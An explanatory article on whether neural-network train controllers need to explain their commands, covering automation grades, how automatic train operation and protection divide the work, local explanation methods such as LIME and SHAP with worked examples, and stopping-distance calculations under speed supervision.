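# Must automated trains explain their decisions? Safety standards and unexplained control systems

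## How automated trains are driven and protected

On an automated train, a technical system does some or all of the driver's work. London's Victoria line opened in 1968 with trains that accelerated and braked by themselves while a member of staff sat in the cab. Metros with nobody in the cab followed from 1981. At the end of 2023 such lines covered 2,279 km in sixty cities, about 11 per cent of the world's metro length, according to *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), a statistical brief from UITP, the international association of public transport.

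Railway companies normally build software whose behaviour they can fully predict, explain and verify (Seisenberger, ter Beek and colleagues, *Safe and Secure Future AI-Driven Railway Technologies*, 2022). Researchers now train neural networks to drive trains, and such a network may drive well even though no engineer can say why it gave a particular command. Whether a railway may use one is a matter for safety standards, regulators and accident investigators, and depends a good deal on what the driving software does and which other systems surround it.

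### Grades of automation

The usual scale for train automation comes from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical equipment. *Railway applications* (2025), the current edition of the IEC's standard for urban railways, defines a grade of automation (GoA) by how staff and the system share responsibility for the basic functions of running a train. The table follows the summary of the scale in Xie and Yang's *A review of artificial intelligence in train driving and control* (2025).

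| Grade | Who accelerates and brakes | Who watches the track | Who handles departure and emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoA 0 | Driver, on sight, with no continuous supervision | Driver | Staff |
| GoA 1 | Driver, under continuous supervision by the system | Driver | Staff |
| GoA 2 | System | Driver | Staff |
| GoA 3 | System | No driver in the front cab | A member of staff on board; the system may handle departure |
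| GoA 4 | System | No staff on board | System, with human help after major events such as a derailment |

The Victoria line runs at GoA 2. Main-line railways adopted this grade later. *safe.trAIn* (Zeller, 2025), a Siemens engineer's keynote on a German project for driverless regional trains, gives Thameslink, which crosses central London, as one example. London's Docklands Light Railway has long run at GoA 3, with an attendant on board who looks after the doors and can drive if the automatic system fails.

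Copenhagen's metro has no staff on board. Railway Gazette's *King inaugurates København M4 extension* (2024) describes a GoA 4 network of 43 km and 44 stations, which carried 120 million passengers in 2023. Sydney's driverless M1 line has been a continuous 66 km route since 30 October 2026, when the city reopened a converted 130-year-old suburban railway as part of it, according to OKDiario's *Una vía de tren de 130 años convertida en metro sin conductor* (2026). The builders put 360 automatic doors along the platforms of the ten converted stations.

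Driverless trains have spread mainly on metros, partly because those doors, along with walls and fences, keep people off the track, so nobody needs to look out for them. Open railways lack these barriers, so moving from GoA 2 to GoA 3 there requires a machine that can recognise a person or a fallen tree. Zeller calls this the key technical challenge and expects that only machine learning can meet it. Trials are under way. Europe's Rail, the European Union's rail research partnership, reports that the Czech company AŽD Praha demonstrated EDITA, a passenger train with cameras and lidar (laser distance sensors), on a 24 km track in September 2025.

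The system already controls traction and braking at GoA 2, with a driver still in the cab, so a railway could replace readable driving software with a neural network without removing anyone from the train.

### Signalling, protection and driving

Three technical jobs keep an automated train moving safely, and railways give them to separate systems.

Signalling keeps trains apart. Its core is the interlocking, which links points and signals so that nobody can set them in an unsafe combination, such as a clear signal over points that lead into an occupied track. Once a route is free, the signalling gives the train a movement authority, which is permission to run only as far as a specific location.

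Automatic train protection (ATP) keeps the train within that limit. Equipment beside the track sends the train its speed restrictions, the track data and the position of the train ahead. The on-board unit uses these and the train's braking rate to calculate the highest speed from which the train can still slow down or stop in time. It compares this speed with the measured speed throughout the journey. Xie and Yang write that if the train goes too fast, the ATP sounds an alarm, then applies the service brake and finally the emergency brake.

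Automatic train operation (ATO) drives the train. It controls traction and braking between stations, stops the train at the right place and, on many lines, opens the doors. A fourth system, automatic train supervision, manages the timetable for the whole line and sends the ATO its departure and arrival times. It does not control how hard the train accelerates at a given moment.

The examples in IEC's definition of "control" illustrate the difference between ATO and ATP. The standard gives commanding acceleration or braking to hold a speed within a few kilometres per hour as an example of control that is not safety-related. Its example of safety-related control is commanding the emergency brakes when the train exceeds its limit. An assessor treats these commands very differently, even though the same train may receive both within a second of each other.

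### One run between two stations

UITP puts the average distance between metro stops at 1,376 metres. The following example uses invented but realistic figures for a train on a level run of that length. The train accelerates at 1 metre per second squared to 20 metres per second (72 km/h), which takes 20 seconds and 200 metres. If it then cruises at that speed for 926 metres and brakes at 0.8 metres per second squared over the last 250 metres, the whole run takes about 91 seconds.

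The ATO can instead cut the motors at 200 metres and let the train coast. If friction and air resistance slow the train by 0.04 metres per second squared, it will still be doing nearly 18 metres per second when it has to brake, about 200 metres before the stopping point. This run takes about 94 seconds, under three seconds longer than without coasting. It uses roughly 15 per cent less energy at the wheels, because the motors don't work against resistance through the middle of the run.

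In the last phase, the ATO adjusts the brake continuously so that the train stops with its doors opposite the platform doors, usually to within a few tens of centimetres. Braking hard and then releasing suddenly would also stop the train in the right place, but it would jolt standing passengers.

Both runs stay below the speed the ATP allows. Most of the ATO's choices are likewise between many safe ways to cover the distance, and which is best depends on the timetable, the electricity bill and passenger comfort.

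### The acceleration policy

The rule by which the ATO makes these choices is the acceleration policy. In mathematical terms it is a function

*u* = π(*s*, *v*, *g*, *L*, *T*)

where *s* is the train's position, *v* its speed, *g* the gradient, *L* the speed limit and *T* the time remaining until the train is due. The output *u* is the command. On a convenient scale it runs from −1 for full service braking through 0 for coasting to +1 for full traction. The ATO measures the inputs and evaluates the function again many times during a run. Engineers can build π in several ways, and they differ a great deal in how much a reader can learn from them.

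The oldest and simplest method is a fixed speed profile. Engineers work out the run in advance and store it as a table. For the coasting run above, the table could have three lines: full traction to 200 metres, coast to 1,175 metres, then brake to a stop. Anyone who asks why the train was coasting at 600 metres can look at the second line. However, the table doesn't adjust to conditions on the day. If a headwind has slowed the train to 18.2 metres per second at 600 metres, where the plan has 19.2, the train still coasts as the table prescribes and arrives late.

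A feedback controller corrects for this. It compares the measured speed with the target speed *v*\* and responds in proportion to the difference:

*u* = *K*ₚ(*v*\* − *v*) + *K*ᵢ ∫(*v*\* − *v*) d*t*

The first term reacts to the present error and the second to the error that has built up over time. An engineer sets the two gains, *K*ₚ and *K*ᵢ, by hand and tunes them in tests. With *K*ₚ at 0.3 and no accumulated error, the train in the headwind gets a command of 0.3, or 30 per cent of full traction. This command is easy to explain, because the train was 1 metre per second too slow and the controller gives 30 per cent for each metre per second. An engineer can also predict what a larger gain would do. Many newer designs use model predictive control, which calculates the next stretch of the run from a model of the train and picks the sequence of commands that scores best. *Review on Electric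 Railway System Optimization* (2026) calls it a cornerstone of railway operation control. It is harder to follow by hand, but an engineer can still read the model and the scoring criteria.

A neural network trained by reinforcement learning develops its driving rule through simulated runs, rather than having engineers write it. The engineers write the simulator and a reward, which is a score that falls when the simulated train wastes energy, arrives late or misses its stopping point. At first, the network's commands are more or less arbitrary. After each run, or at intervals within it, a training algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, in the direction that should raise the score. This is repeated over a very large number of attempts, and the final set of weights is the finished policy.

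The train in the headwind may now get a command of 0.27, a value that comes from neither a table nor a gain. A small network with the five inputs above and two layers of 256 units has 67,585 weights, and thousands of them generally contribute to each command. Engineers can inspect every multiplication, and the same network with the same inputs will normally give 0.27 again. But no step in the calculation corresponds to a reason, such as "the train is late" or "the station is near".

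One could try to write the network out as rules, but the list would be useless to a reader. In a common type of network, each unit is either on or off for a given input, and each pattern of on and off units gives one linear formula for the command. The pattern therefore amounts to a rule of the form "if the situation falls in this region, apply this formula". The first layer alone, with 256 units and five inputs, can divide the possible situations into as many as nine billion regions. A trained network will use far fewer, but the borders between them need not match anything a driver would recognise.

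With only five inputs, an engineer could try twenty values of each, or 3.2 million combinations, and plot the commands to check that the network coasts and brakes in sensible places. This reveals the general pattern, which the same method could not do for an image-recognition network with thousands of pixels as inputs. It becomes much harder once the network has a memory. The speed controller in Sophia University's *Researchers develop a new reinforcement learning framework* (2026) retains information from earlier in the run because motors and brakes respond with a delay. Two trains at the same place and speed, with the same time in hand, can therefore get different commands because of differences in stored numbers that have no labels.

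Controllers other than neural networks can also be nearly unreadable, even when there is a strong argument for their safety. Computer scientists can automatically derive a driving strategy from a formal model of the railway so that the strategy is safe within the model. Seisenberger and colleagues note that controllers made this way tend to be large and to list cases instead of stating conditions, and they suggest decision trees as a more readable form.

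### Learned driving in 2025 and 2026

Published work from these two years describes learned acceleration policies in simulation and research. None of the works discussed here documents one in regular passenger service.

The Sophia University controller shows how far the research has come. Miyatake and Lyu trained the network on examples of expert driving, then let it improve by trial and error. They added a safety filter that overrides commands that would break a speed limit or leave too little distance to brake. The controller has been trained and tested only on a computer. In simulated runs of about two kilometres, with hills and changing speed limits, it came close to the theoretical minimum energy use and outperformed four widely used learning algorithms.

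*Practical intelligent automatic train operations*, a December 2025 paper from the Beijing Institute of Technology, presents a learned controller that its developers "successfully applied to the real-world case" of Xi'an Metro Line 9. The paper's summary does not establish that the controller has driven trains in passenger service. The method includes building a detailed simulation of the line, and applying a controller to a real line's data is a much smaller step than putting it in charge of the line's trains.

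Xie and Yang write that the decision layer of an ATO system generates driving curves with model predictive control and reinforcement learning. They cite a 2018 paper for this but do not name any railway that does it. Overall, they judge that artificial intelligence in train driving is "still in its infancy".

Suppliers seldom publish their control software, so a learned policy may be in use somewhere without any public account of it. The driverless metros in Copenhagen, Sydney and elsewhere show that trains can run without drivers, but they cannot serve as evidence that learned driving is safe until a supplier or operator documents the use of a learned policy.

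### The basic vocabulary of railway safety

A hazard is a condition that could lead to an accident. Exceeding the permitted speed on a curve is a hazard even if the train gets through safely. Much of railway safety engineering deals with hazards because accidents are too rare to provide useful statistics. The tolerable hazard rate (THR) is the highest acceptable rate, per operating hour, for a given hazard. Engineers use it to work out how dependable each safety function must be and express the result as a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. ATP systems typically have to reach SIL 4.

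The company that wants to run the system sets all this out in a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The use matters because an argument that holds for a metro in a closed tunnel may fail for the same train on a line with level crossings.

A controller is opaque if its individual outputs cannot be traced to reasons that a competent engineer can follow. Opacity differs from secrecy, since a supplier may refuse to show its customer a feedback controller that its own engineers understand. It also differs from unpredictability, since an opaque controller may always give the same command for the same inputs. The trained network above is opaque because even its makers, who can inspect every weight, cannot work out the reasons for its individual outputs.

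Seisenberger and colleagues suggest that a railway may have to treat learned components as black boxes and build a safety shield around them that enforces the limits while the train runs. ATP already does something similar for any ATO, whether or not people can read the ATO's logic. This raises the question of whether anyone must be able to explain a train's individual commands when another system guards against their worst effects. If not, the next question is what may replace the explanation, and how much of it a railway would have to show before the train carries passengers.

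## What it can mean for a train to explain a decision

In the example of the train slowed by a headwind, the neural network commanded 27 per cent of full traction. No single answer would satisfy everyone who might ask why. A safety assessor wants to know what the network will do on other days and gradients, while a passenger mostly wants to know when the train will arrive. Engineers, regulators and researchers use the word "explanation" for at least six different things, and a railway can have some of them without the others. A demand for an "explainable" train therefore means little unless people specify which they want.

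### Six kinds of explanation

Before the train ran, engineers decided how many points the reward should deduct for a late arrival, which gradients to put in the simulator and whether to add a safety filter. They can document their reasons for these design choices as fully for a neural network as for a feedback controller. A reader would learn why the engineers rewarded low energy use, but not why the command at 600 metres was 0.27.

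An account of the whole model covers what the policy does over its full range of inputs. For the feedback controller, the formula with its two gains is such an account. For a neural network, engineers can train a simpler model, such as a decision tree, to imitate the network, and then read the tree. *ReShap* (2026), a method for making learned policies readable, rates such a copy by its fidelity, which is the share of states in which the copy and the original choose the same action:

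*F* = (1/|*S*|) Σ 1[π̂(*s*) = π(*s*)]

Here π is the original policy, π̂ the copy and *S* the set of states tested. The bracket equals 1 when the two policies match and 0 otherwise. A train's commands vary continuously, so engineers would first have to group them, for instance into traction, coasting and braking. Suppose a tree then matches the network in 97 per cent of 3.2 million input combinations tested. It still differs in 96,000, and the percentage doesn't show whether these are scattered or all lie in the last fifty metres before a platform.

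A local explanation covers one output for one input, for example "the command was 0.27 mainly because the train was slow for this point in the run". The same explanation may not apply 200 metres further along the track.

A causal account of an event covers much more than the controller. If a train overruns a platform by four metres, the causes may include a wet rail, a worn brake, a wrong position reading and the network's command. For each one, investigators ask whether the overrun would have happened without it. A local explanation of the command helps them assess only that possible cause, and it is of little use if the brake failed.

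A message to passengers or controllers is a short statement for people who have to wait or act. A message such as "We are waiting for a platform and expect to move in two minutes" leaves out nearly all the causes, which is an advantage for most passengers.

In a replay, engineers load the network's weights, the recorded inputs and any stored memory, run the calculation again and get 0.27. This confirms which system produced the command and from what data, but it doesn't explain why the system produced that command.

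### Predictable, verifiable and auditable without reasons

Three other properties are often mistaken for explanation. One is predictability, which means that people can forecast what a controller will do. Staff who have watched a neural network drive trains on a line for a year may know exactly where it starts to coast without knowing how its weights produce this behaviour. Leach's presentation for Britain's Rail Safety and Standards Board, *Optimising human/AI performance by integrating human factors into the design and operation*, describes AI systems as less predictable than preprogrammed automation because they adapt and their outputs are probabilistic. This is true of a system that keeps learning in service, but much less true of a network whose weights the supplier froze before delivery.

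Verifiability means engineers can check a system against a stated requirement. For example, they can prove that a safety filter never passes a traction command that would take the train above the speed limit, and the proof holds whatever the network behind the filter does. Auditability means an outsider can tell from the records who approved the system, which version was on the train and what tests it had passed.

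A system can also have the explanation without these properties. A small company might build a readable feedback controller but keep no test records. Everyone could understand its commands, but an auditor could not confirm that anybody had tested the version now in service.

### Who needs which explanation

| Person | Typical question | What answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Why have we stopped here, and for how long? | A message |
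| Control-room operator | Is this train faulty, and may it go on? | A message with the train's status and any fault |
| Safety assessor | Will it behave acceptably everywhere we approve it? | Reasons for the design, an account of the whole model, test evidence |
| Accident investigator | What led to this, and what would have prevented it? | A replay and a causal account, with local explanations as one source |

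Passengers may care about the form of a message as well as its content. In *Explainability*, a guide for makers of self-driving cars, Omeiza and Kunze report a user study that compared four kinds of message. Some participants heard only what the car was doing, and others heard why it did it, why it did not do something else, or what it would do if circumstances changed. Only the "why not" group made more positive comments about trust afterwards, and it also did best in tasks about the driving events, except those about near misses. On a metro, a "why not" message could be "We have stopped here and not at the platform because another train is still in it." The study measured how people responded, so it cannot show whether an explanation accurately described how the software worked.

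The operator has less time than anyone else listed in the table and has to act on what the system reports. Leach describes a hypothetical camera system that watches platforms for trespassers. A safety officer notices that it keeps flagging people in hoodies and escalates this. An investigation finds that the system had learned to associate hoodies with trespass, and engineers recalibrate it. The officer could spot the pattern without an explanation, but the people who had to correct the system needed one.

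*Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* (2023), from the research project SAFEXPLAIN, suggests two uses of explanations for assessors. The project's railway case is a detector trained to recognize people and obstacles. Explanations may help show a certification authority that the developers trained the detector properly, and they may also serve as a diagnostic check while the train runs. The second use is more demanding because the explanation becomes part of a safety system, and somebody has to show that it is dependable.

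An investigator works backwards from one event and can only replay what the train recorded.

### Writing the needs down as requirements

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has a standard that turns such needs into things an assessor can check. AI Standards Hub's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2022) dates the publication of IEEE 7001-2021 to 4 March 2022 and includes vehicles with automated driving systems in the standard's scope. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), several of whom helped to write the draft standard, described it in *IEEE P7001*. The draft defines transparency as the transfer of honest information, relevant to the causes of an action, in a form meaningful to the recipient. Explainability is the part of transparency that non-experts can use.

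The standard treats users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers separately. Each group has a scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. At each level, the assessor decides only whether the system demonstrably has the required property. The draft levels for robots, abbreviated here, were as follows for two of the groups.

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
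| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the situation around the robot |
| 2 | An interactive manual or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | A log that also gives the reasons for those decisions |
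| 5 | Not defined | Tools to visualise the log |

The investigators' levels are cumulative and the users' are not, so a maker may offer users a "why" function without an interactive manual.

With this scale, a railway can replace "the ATO shall be explainable" with "the ATO shall record its inputs and its command, with the date and time, whenever it evaluates the policy". This requirement roughly corresponds to level 2 for investigators, and the neural network meets it as easily as the feedback controller does. Level 4 is much harder for the network to meet. How much that matters depends on whether a command of 0.27 counts as a high-level decision. Skipping a station surely does, but in most designs the network that controls traction doesn't make that choice.

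The draft's lowest level for certifiers requires documents showing how the maker verified and validated the system. Higher levels may add source code, the materials needed to repeat the tests and, for learning systems, the composition and origin of the training data. Winfield and colleagues do not list reasons for individual outputs among these items, so a neural controller could reach a high level for certifiers but only a low one for investigators.

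Under the standard, the levels a product needs depend on a risk assessment. In a worked example about a hospital vacuum cleaner, Winfield and colleagues specify level 3 for investigators and consider level 4 unnecessary, because the machine has few behaviours and does not learn. By the same reasoning, the case for level 4 is stronger for a learned train controller. The drafters admit, however, that some of the higher levels depend on techniques that are not ready for use. They also discussed, and did not settle, whether a neural network is transparent if people can inspect every part of it but cannot understand the resulting behaviour.

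The standard's definition requires the information to be honest, so a function that gives a fluent but false answer to "why did you just do that?" would not meet it. Assessors therefore have to compare the function's answers with what the software actually does.

### Three cases

Suppose a driverless train stops in a tunnel for four minutes with no announcement. Its movement authority has run out because the train ahead is still at the platform. The signalling records show why the train stopped and when, to the second, and any signalling engineer could follow them. But the passengers have had no explanation, and a more readable ATO would not give them one. A neural network in the ATO would not make the announcement any harder either, because the reason for the stop lies in the signalling.

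Suppose instead that the track ahead was clear and the neural network itself applied the brakes. Telling passengers "We are waiting for the train ahead" would calm them, but it would be false. The operator has to find out whether the train is fit to continue. A replay may later show that one sensor reported a speed of zero, which would be enough to find the fault without examining the network's weights.

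The second case is a feedback controller whose gains an engineer tuned by trial and error. With *K*ₚ at 0.2 the train arrived late, at 0.4 it jolted standing passengers, and at 0.3 it did neither, so she kept 0.3. Those trials are the only reason she can give for her choice. The controller is still not opaque, because anyone can trace each command to the speed error and the gains. Reinforcement learning also sets its numbers by trial and error, so that method cannot be what makes a network opaque. The network differs because nobody can state the separate effects of the 67,585 numbers its training algorithm adjusted, whereas the engineer adjusted two numbers with known effects.

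The third case is a human driver who brakes 150 metres earlier than usual and cannot say why. If his manager presses him, he may come up with a reason, but no one can recreate his state of mind and change one detail of the scene to test whether that reason is the true one. Engineers can run this kind of test on a network. But the driver may remember that something looked odd beside the fence, and an inspector can go and look.

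Railways accept unexplained actions of this kind from drivers whose training, examinations and past driving they have checked. Whether passengers are owed more when a machine drives is an ethical question that this comparison alone cannot settle.

### How engineers produce a local explanation

The usual method treats the network as a black box. Engineers change the inputs slightly, record how the output changes and fit a simple model to the results. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the train in the headwind is at 600 metres, travelling at 18.2 metres per second instead of the planned 19.2. It also left the last station late and has two seconds less to spare than planned. Engineers feed the network five versions of this situation and keep the other inputs fixed.

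| Speed (m/s) | Time remaining | Command |
|---|---|---|
| 18.2 | As it was | 0.27 |
| 17.7 | As it was | 0.42 |
| 18.7 | As it was | 0.14 |
| 18.2 | 2 seconds less | 0.35 |
| 18.2 | 2 seconds more | 0.19 |

The linear formula that fits these five commands best is

*u* ≈ 0.274 − 0.28 Δ*v* − 0.04 Δ*T*

where Δ*v* is the change in speed in metres per second and Δ*T* the change in remaining time in seconds. In words, the network gives about 28 per cent less traction for each extra metre per second and 4 per cent less for each extra second in hand. This is a local explanation, and it looks rather like the rule of the feedback controller.

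LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), one of the best-known methods, does this on a larger scale. It makes many randomly changed versions of the input and fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to versions close to the original. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, used 200 versions for each output they explained. For a policy that chooses among separate actions, such as coasting or braking, *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) treats the choice as a classification and fits LIME's simple model to it.

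Other methods compare the situation with a reference, here the planned run. Ablation replaces one input at a time with its planned value and records the change in the command. SHAP, another widely used method, builds on Shapley values from game theory. It starts from the reference, switches the inputs to their actual values one after another, and averages each input's effect over all possible orders. Both methods need the network's command for a train at the planned speed but still two seconds late, which is 0.10. SHAP also needs the command for a train at the planned speed and on time, which is 0.00 (coasting).

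To calculate the Shapley value of the speed shortfall, engineers average its effect over both orders. If the speed changes first, the command rises from 0.00 to 0.19. If the lost time changes first, the command is already at 0.10 and the speed takes it to 0.27, a rise of 0.17. The average is 0.18. The three methods divide the command as follows.

| Method | Due to low speed | Due to lost time | Sum |
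|---|---|---|---|
| Local linear formula | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Shapley values | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Ablation | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

All three methods identify the low speed as the main factor. They give different estimates of how much it contributed because the network's response is nonlinear, and each method handles that nonlinearity differently.

*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) searches outwards from the actual situation for the connected set of situations in which the policy would act the same way, and for the smallest change that makes it act differently. It doesn't fit a formula. In a simulated taxi task, the trained policy's choice to pick up a passenger held in only three situations, which differed only in the destination, while a choice to drive south held in 125. In another simulated task, the policy chose to move forward in one situation, but almost any small change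 made it turn. The search gives exact answers, but it works only if situations are described in discrete steps, so engineers would have to round a train's speed and position first.

Researchers have applied these methods to control systems. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists a version of SHAP for vehicle speed control and a report that LIME is too slow for real-time use. An assessor or investigator can wait for the calculation, but an operator with a stopped train may not be able to.

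### Whether the explanation is true of the model

A local explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model actually does. For a method like LIME, the usual test is how well the simple formula reproduces the network's outputs on the altered inputs, measured by *R*². A value of 1 is a perfect fit, and a negative value means the formula does worse than always guessing the same number, according to *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026).

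The formula for the train scores 0.998 on its five points. But it predicts that at the planned speed, with the time left unchanged, the network would command −0.006, practically coasting, when the actual command is 0.10. An engineer who trusted the formula would conclude that the low speed accounts for all the traction, when more than a third of it would remain at the planned speed. The formula misleads here because its excellent fit was for speed changes of half a metre per second, and the engineer was asking about a change of one metre per second.

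Researchers have many other tests. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) analyses eight and sorts them into three families. Tests in the first family check whether the numbers in an explanation match the changes in the output. Those in the second remove the inputs that the explanation names and check that the output changes. Those in the third keep those inputs, alter or remove the rest, and check that the output stays the same. The paper proves that common tests from these families can rank the same two explanations in opposite order.

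Two tests of an explanation can disagree, as an invented example shows. Suppose a network brakes at 0.5 if a platform is near or a lower speed limit is about to begin, and adds 0.1 on a downhill gradient. All three conditions hold, so it brakes at 0.6. Engineers could explain this by the platform or by the gradient. One test is to keep only the condition given as the explanation. The network brakes at 0.5 with only the platform and at 0.1 with only the gradient, so the platform is clearly the better explanation. The other test is to remove that condition. Removing the platform changes nothing, because the upcoming lower speed limit is enough to keep the braking at 0.6. Removing the gradient reduces the braking to 0.5, so the gradient is the better explanation by this test.

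Shanklin and colleagues conclude that no criterion is correct for every purpose and that people must justify their choice by how they will use the explanation. They studied letters that tell American consumers why a lender refused them credit, but the same reasoning applies to railways. An investigator who asks what would have prevented the braking needs the removal test, and must remove causes in combination, because removing only the platform or only the speed limit would not have prevented it. Some tests also favour particular methods. Shapley values add up to the difference from the reference by construction, so they pass any test of whether the parts add up, a pass that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls trivial.

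One way to avoid the disagreement is to test explanation methods on models whose workings are known. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small neural networks by hand so that they knew the correct explanation in advance. On networks that add up weighted inputs, every method was almost exactly right. The results were worse when some inputs cancelled the effect of others. The average squared error was then 0.470 for Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by fitting a linear model; 0.179 for LIME with an ordinary linear fit; and 0.055 for a slower method that estimates Shapley values by sampling. The three methods ranked in the same order on networks trained in the normal way.

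This result matters for trains because an acceleration policy contains such cancellations. For example, a late train needs more traction unless it is already at the speed limit. Lee and colleagues also found a fault in a popular software library. One method's error on a test fell from 62.9 to zero once they applied it as its inventors had specified. A railway that relies on explanations would therefore have to check the explanation software too.

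Pereira and colleagues compared three explanation methods, LIME, Kernel SHAP and ablation, on 32 tabular datasets. They scored faithfulness from −1 to 1 and averaged the scores within groups of models with different accuracy. In cases that all the models classified correctly, the averages were −0.08 to 0.28 for LIME, 0.28 to 0.57 for Kernel SHAP and 0.81 to 0.94 for ablation. They warn that this test probably favours ablation because the two work in much the same way, and the three methods differed little on a second faithfulness test. LIME's explanations generally changed least when the inputs changed slightly, which shows that an explanation can be stable without being faithful. Faithfulness tended to be lower, especially for LIME, in cases that all the models got wrong, which are the cases an investigator is most likely to examine. The models were logistic regressions and collections of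 decision trees, so the figures may not carry over to neural networks.

The evidence on neural networks points to the same weakness in linear formulas. In *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), LIME did poorly on networks that predicted the energy use of buildings, because the relationship was strongly non-linear. Curved formulas can do better. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) reports that a version of LIME that uses them had significantly lower errors on every dataset and type of model tested, including a neural network. But curved formulas are harder to read, which makes them less useful as explanations.

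Engineers often don't need a fitted formula to explain an acceleration policy with five inputs. They can put the planned speed into the network and read off 0.10, which is exact for that situation. But they must choose situations that can occur. If they enter a steep gradient at a place where the track is level, the network wasn't trained on such inputs, so its response is weak evidence of how it drives. If the network has a memory, they must also restore the numbers it had stored at that moment in the run. This method doesn't work for an obstacle detector, because changing one pixel among thousands reveals almost nothing about whether the network recognised the person on the track.

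## Unexplained acceleration under independent speed supervision

A railway needs to explain individual traction commands only if people's safety depends on them, and with ATP on board, it may not. A badly driven train causes a collision or a derailment by going too fast or too far. The ATP brakes the train in time, regardless of how the ATO chose its command. On this argument, a neural network in the ATO is no more likely to cause a collision than a feedback controller, and the railway should focus on proving that the ATP works.

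The argument works only if the ATP's limit holds for every command the ATO could give and the ATP keeps working when the ATO goes wrong. An ATO can also hurt people through jolts and badly placed stops, which limits on speed and distance don't prevent, so a railway needs separate protection against them.

### How European specifications divide the duties

Main-line railways in Europe share a common form of ATP, the European Train Control System (ETCS). ERTMS Users Group's *Automatic Train Operation* leaves safety supervision to ETCS and driving to ATO. The European Union Agency for Railways (ERA, 2024) classifies ATO as not safety-critical in its operational requirements and assigns the related safety requirements to ETCS or to the train's own control and management system.

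The ATO and the protection system also have separate technical documents. ERA's *ERTMS/ATO System Requirements Specification* (2023) covers the ATO, while *Safety Requirements for the Technical Interoperability of ETCS* (2023), from UNISIG, a group of signalling manufacturers, covers the protection system. In principle, a supplier could therefore replace a feedback controller in the ATO with a neural network without changing the safety argument for ETCS.

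The division is less settled for trains that take over more of the driver's work. Europe's Rail's *D8.3 Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2026), from the R2DATO project on automated and autonomous trains, looks for dangerous situations that failures of three main ATO modules could cause and derives safety requirements to control them. It also lists open points that affect safety. The project's safety team did not know whether anyone had planned the time and staff to bring these requirements into the system specification.

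### A stopping distance that covers the worst command

Suppose a train is travelling at 22 metres per second (79 km/h) on level track towards the end of its movement authority. When the ATP intervenes, 1.5 seconds pass before the brakes act. The railway then relies on a guaranteed deceleration of 0.8 metres per second squared, though on most days the brakes will slow the train faster.

If the speed stays the same during the delay, the train covers 33 metres before the brakes act. It needs another 22² / (2 × 0.8) = 302.5 metres to stop, for a total of about 336 metres.

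But the ATO may be commanding full traction at that moment, and the motors may keep pulling throughout the delay. If they accelerate the train at 1 metre per second squared, it reaches 23.5 metres per second before the brakes act. It covers 34 metres during the delay and 345 metres while braking, or about 379 metres in all. The general formula is

*D* = *vT* + ½*AT*² + (*v* + *AT*)² / 2*b*

where *v* is the speed when the ATP intervenes, *T* the delay, *A* the strongest acceleration the train can produce and *b* the guaranteed braking rate.

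The difference is about 44 metres, and all but one metre of it comes from the train starting to brake at a higher speed. If an ATP allowed only 336 metres and the ATO was accelerating, the train would pass the end of its authority at about 8 metres per second (30 km/h).

An ATP that allows 379 metres also allows enough distance for any other command. Suppose the network switches erratically between full traction and coasting during the delay. The train's acceleration still never exceeds *A*, so after *t* seconds its speed is at most *v* + *At*. It therefore cannot travel further during the delay, or begin braking at a higher speed, than a train under constant full traction. The engineer needs to know only the maximum acceleration, which can be worked out from the motors and the train's mass without examining the network's weights.

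The longer distance means the ATP has to intervene 44 metres earlier, or two seconds at this speed. A railway can avoid much of this increase by cutting traction before the brakes are ready. If the motors stop pulling after half a second and the train rolls at a steady speed for the remaining second, it needs only 350 metres. The neural network's opacity does not add to the distance, because a feedback controller may also be accelerating when the ATP intervenes and so needs the same margin.

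### What the supervision depends on

The calculation assumes that the ATP has the correct speed. If the ATP and the ATO share a sensor that reads 20 metres per second when the train is travelling at 22, the ATP will allow 320 metres and intervene 59 metres too late. The same fault may also have caused the ATO to accelerate. The two systems therefore need separate measurements, or at least a way to detect a faulty one. The ATP must also be able to cut the traction and apply the brakes without relying on the ATO's computer, which may have failed.

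The ATO's braking can distort the ATP's speed measurement even if the two run on completely separate computers. When wheels slide under hard braking, they turn too slowly for the train's speed, so an ATP that measures speed from the wheels will read too low. A policy that brakes late and hard in the rain will cause more of these false readings than a gentle one. Engineers can reduce the problem with radar or satellite positioning, which some trains already have, or by limiting how hard the ATO may brake on wet rails.

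How often the ATO relies on the ATP also matters. The rate of failed interventions is the number of interventions per hour multiplied by the probability that the ATP fails when needed. If the old ATO triggered the ATP once in a thousand hours and the new network triggers it every hour, failed interventions become a thousand times more frequent with the same ATP. A railway can count interventions in simulation and trials, and should set a limit on them before it accepts the network.

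Track data matter as much as speed. On a 1 per cent downhill gradient, gravity adds to the acceleration during the delay and then works against the brakes, so the stopping distance grows from 379 to about 433 metres. An ATP whose stored map shows the track as level will intervene 53 metres too late.

Slippery rails can increase the stopping distance much more. If fallen leaves halve the braking rate to 0.4 metres per second squared, the train needs about 724 metres to stop. The railway has to choose a guaranteed braking rate that covers such days, or lower the speed limit when they occur. Choosing a rate is difficult even when the rails are in good condition. *Railway Virtual Coupling* (2023), a survey of methods for running trains very close together, notes that many variable steps lie between a braking command and the force at the wheels. The maximum available force is often much lower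 at high speed.

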